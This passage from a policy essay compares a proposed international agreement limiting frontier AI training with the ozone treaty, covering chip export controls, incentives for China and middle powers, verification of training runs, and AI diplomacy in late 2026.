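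The chip ban would also directly reduce the danger, since a non-party without enough chips could not train a frontier model. Members would therefore have a reason to enforce it even if it persuaded nobody to join. But industry would be less helpful, because chipmakers would lose customers, whereas CFC producers wanted a trade ban to protect them from unregulated rivals. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States.

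An import ban on goods made with AI would be as hard to enforce as the abandoned ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a prohibited model to design a car. Members could more easily stop non-parties from renting chips in members' data centres, because the data centres' owners can find out who their customers are.

Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol, but Article 4 allowed parties to trade with a non-party that complied with the treaty. Under Article I of the AI draft, only parties may own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips and the factories that make them. Read literally, this would exclude Taiwan's TSMC, the main maker of advanced chips. China would probably object to Taiwan joining as a state, so the agreement would need an exception like the Montreal Protocol's.

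The last row of the table is the most contentious. If sanctions failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a country's AI development. The ozone treaty's penalties were mild enough for most governments to accept as fair. A country might see these much stronger measures as a threat from two powerful states, especially if it had no seat on their council.

### American export controls in late 2026

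The United States already limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, but it introduced the limits in October 2022 mainly to slow China's military and technological progress. It has since changed the terms several times, and none of the changes has depended on China limiting its AI.

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case instead of normally refusing them. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remained off limits. Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H200, partly to preserve demand for Chinese chips. The episode shows that Washington is willing to bargain over its export controls, though in this case it asked for money.

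On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes the main changes:

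- Exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, or about 20 other restricted countries, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide.
- Data centres that already supply this much have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

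In the earlier example, 750 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about a month. The American rule is therefore too loose to enforce such a limit, though it suits its actual purpose of keeping Chinese companies from renting chips on a large scale.

The controls also fail to keep all restricted chips from Chinese companies. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies used Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

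Still, the United States has already built much of what a chip ban would need. Sellers must investigate who owns their customers, and the Commerce Department can restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, came closer to a membership rule by sorting countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China was among those shut out. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. Even under that rule, countries got better access for being allies and keeping chips secure, not for limiting their own AI development.

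### Would access to chips persuade a country to join?

Barrett's joining rule, b + t + s(k) ≥ c, can also apply to AI. Here, b is mainly the danger a state avoids by not building risky models itself, and the cost c includes the money and power it expected to gain from building them.

The table uses invented values to compare a country that imports all its chips with China, which makes some of its own.

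| | Country without its own chips | China, export controls stay | China, controls lifted if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of its own restraint, b | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Payment, t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade loss avoided, s(k) | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Cost of complying, c | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Net gain from joining | +4 | −25 | −10 |

The first country joins because it has little to give up and would lose its chip supply by staying out. Which countries are already members matters more to it than how many. It could join as soon as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the few other important suppliers had joined, even if most of the world remained outside.

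Export controls give China no such reason to join, because they deny it the best chips whether or not it joins. They would give it a reason only if Washington promised to lift them for members and China believed the promise. Even then, the incentive would weaken as Huawei's chips improve.

The formula leaves out the benefit of other countries' restraint because, in the ozone example, a state received that benefit whether or not it joined. Leaving it out is reasonable for a small country, but neither the United States nor China would accept a strict limit unless the other did too, so by joining, China would also secure American restraint. If that restraint were worth another 20 to China, it would still lose 5 by joining under the existing controls, but would gain 10 if the United States lifted them.

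Lifting the chip bans would be risky for the United States. Suppose China bought 100,000 H100s as a member, then left the agreement. In the earlier example, those chips could complete a training run 100 times the size of the cap in about three weeks. Members could sell chips only to inspected sites, but a government that had decided to leave could expel the inspectors. Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If China already had the chips, rather than still having to build a data centre, the notice period would protect the other members much less.

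Chip bans and payments would be unnecessary if a country benefited enough from its own restraint. If China thought its own models might cause a catastrophe, b could exceed 40 and it would stop without any reward, much as the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this possibility. They think leaders would act if they understood that AI carried even a 10% risk of human extinction. But experts disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task.

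### Payments to middle powers

Most countries have no frontier developer and little prospect of catching up with the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as incentives to join. This resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entitles countries that forgo nuclear weapons to share in peaceful nuclear technology.

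Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a similar bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep chips from countries that might misuse them. In 2020, he and several colleagues had proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body recommended a global AI fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and skills, though not in exchange for limits on AI.

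Access to existing models is probably the cheapest thing to share, because the developers have already paid to train them. But a supplier can withdraw that access, whereas donors could not switch off the machines that refrigerator factories bought with Multilateral Fund grants. A country that relies on a model in an American data centre could lose it, and the November export rule shows how quickly the US government can change the terms.

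Chips on a country's own territory would give it more independence. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the Multilateral Fund's largest budget, about $320 million a year, would buy around 10,000 chips a year. Giving 10,000 chips to each of 50 countries would cost about $16 billion, or 4% of what Anthropic has committed to pay for computing power. But inspectors would have 50 more sites to monitor, and electricity and staff would cost extra.

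Sharing revenue would not spread chips or models, but there may not be much to share. If a windfall clause applied only to profits above 0.1% of world output, which is more than $100 billion a year, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing yet. Fixed contributions from governments, like those to the ozone fund, would be more dependable than a share of profits that developers may never make.

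Middle powers resemble the Fund's recipients because donors could put a reasonable price on much of what these countries would give up. Suppose a country had planned to train a large model in its own languages for its schools and hospitals. Under the agreement, it could adapt an existing model instead. The agreement's fund could pay for the data, engineers and computing time, minus what the country would have spent anyway.

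As with CFCs, governments would have a reason to exaggerate what they were giving up. A country with no serious plans could announce a huge data centre and ask for money to cancel it. The Multilateral Fund refused to pay for CFC capacity installed after July 1995, and an AI fund would probably need a similar cut-off date.

Richer middle powers such as France, Japan and South Korea need money less and would care more about reliable access, the future of their own AI companies and a share in decisions. A council that starts with only the United States and China gives them little influence, though the draft allows for more members.

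### Compensating the United States or China

The losses to the United States and China from limiting frontier AI would be much harder to calculate than the cost of equipment that works without CFCs, which a factory owner can prove with an invoice. Nobody can say what it would be worth to China to break an enemy's codes or defend against a new weapon, or how likely frontier AI is to make either possible. Both governments would also keep their best estimates secret.

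Even a good estimate might not help. The Multilateral Fund could repay a company for a lost business, but money received today may not make up for losing a war later. Congress would not easily approve payments to China either, because senators already object to its status as a developing country under the ozone treaty.

Arms control agreements suggest another form of compensation, in which each side gives up something the other fears. Equal limits are simple but favour the country that is behind, since they let it catch up. Negotiators can also set unequal limits, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan left the arrangement in the 1930s. An unequal limit on AI training might reassure the United States, but China would have little reason to accept a limit that kept it permanently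 behind.

Lifting export controls is therefore probably the most realistic incentive to offer China. It has clear commercial value, requires no money from Congress and benefits American companies too. But it would also give China the chips it would need if the agreement failed.

### Verification without air samples

Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace illegal CFC-11 emissions to eastern China without anyone having to enter the country. AI training releases no gas that monitors could trace. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect, but neither shows whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A site with 750 chips uses only about as much power as a small factory.

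Speed is an even greater problem. A delay of several years was tolerable with CFC-11 because emissions fell again once China acted. But developers can finish a training run in months or less and copy the resulting model anywhere, so inspectors would have to stop a prohibited run before it finished.

Scher and colleagues propose several overlapping checks. Governments would trace chips from the factory, require owners to report them, and watch for unusual electricity use. They would also use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to look for hidden sites. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Voluntary registration would not be enough because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

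The restrictions on research need separate checks. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Inspectors would also look for new methods in permitted training runs, since these would suggest that somebody had done prohibited research.

These measures are much more intrusive than those in the ozone treaty, which relies mainly on countries' own reports. An air sample taken in South Korea reveals nothing about a Chinese factory's customers or designs. An inspector in a data centre might learn commercial or military secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Chips that report their own use without revealing the data could eventually reduce this risk, but the technology is immature. Stricter inspection would make an agreement more trustworthy but less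 attractive to join, particularly for the United States and China, which have the most secrets to protect.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed mostly to exchange information. On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. The text cites earlier efforts, including a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" and the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

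Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several other companies also signed the Paris Call. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists three commitments: a common framework for evaluating models, clearer responsibility for everyone in the industry, and better sharing of information and early warnings. Developers also promised ways to shut down their models. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth.

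The Paris Call resembles the 1985 Vienna Convention, which set up cooperation on ozone research without requiring cuts. But the United States helped negotiate the Vienna Convention, while the two governments that matter most for frontier AI did not sign the Paris Call. The companies' signatures only partly make up for those governments' absence.

The United States and China have a separate dialogue on AI. In September, they agreed to discuss its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had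 been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

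BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither leader's reported remarks included a limit on training or a way to inspect data centres. The military understanding extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could reduce the danger of accidental war but would not slow the development of more capable models. It would also be very hard to verify, since the same weapon can act with or without human approval.

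The incident channel could be a more practical place to start. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Those reports could help build the trust that a staged agreement needs. But Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because the United States is ahead and China still believes it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

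Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, plans to make AI one of its main subjects.
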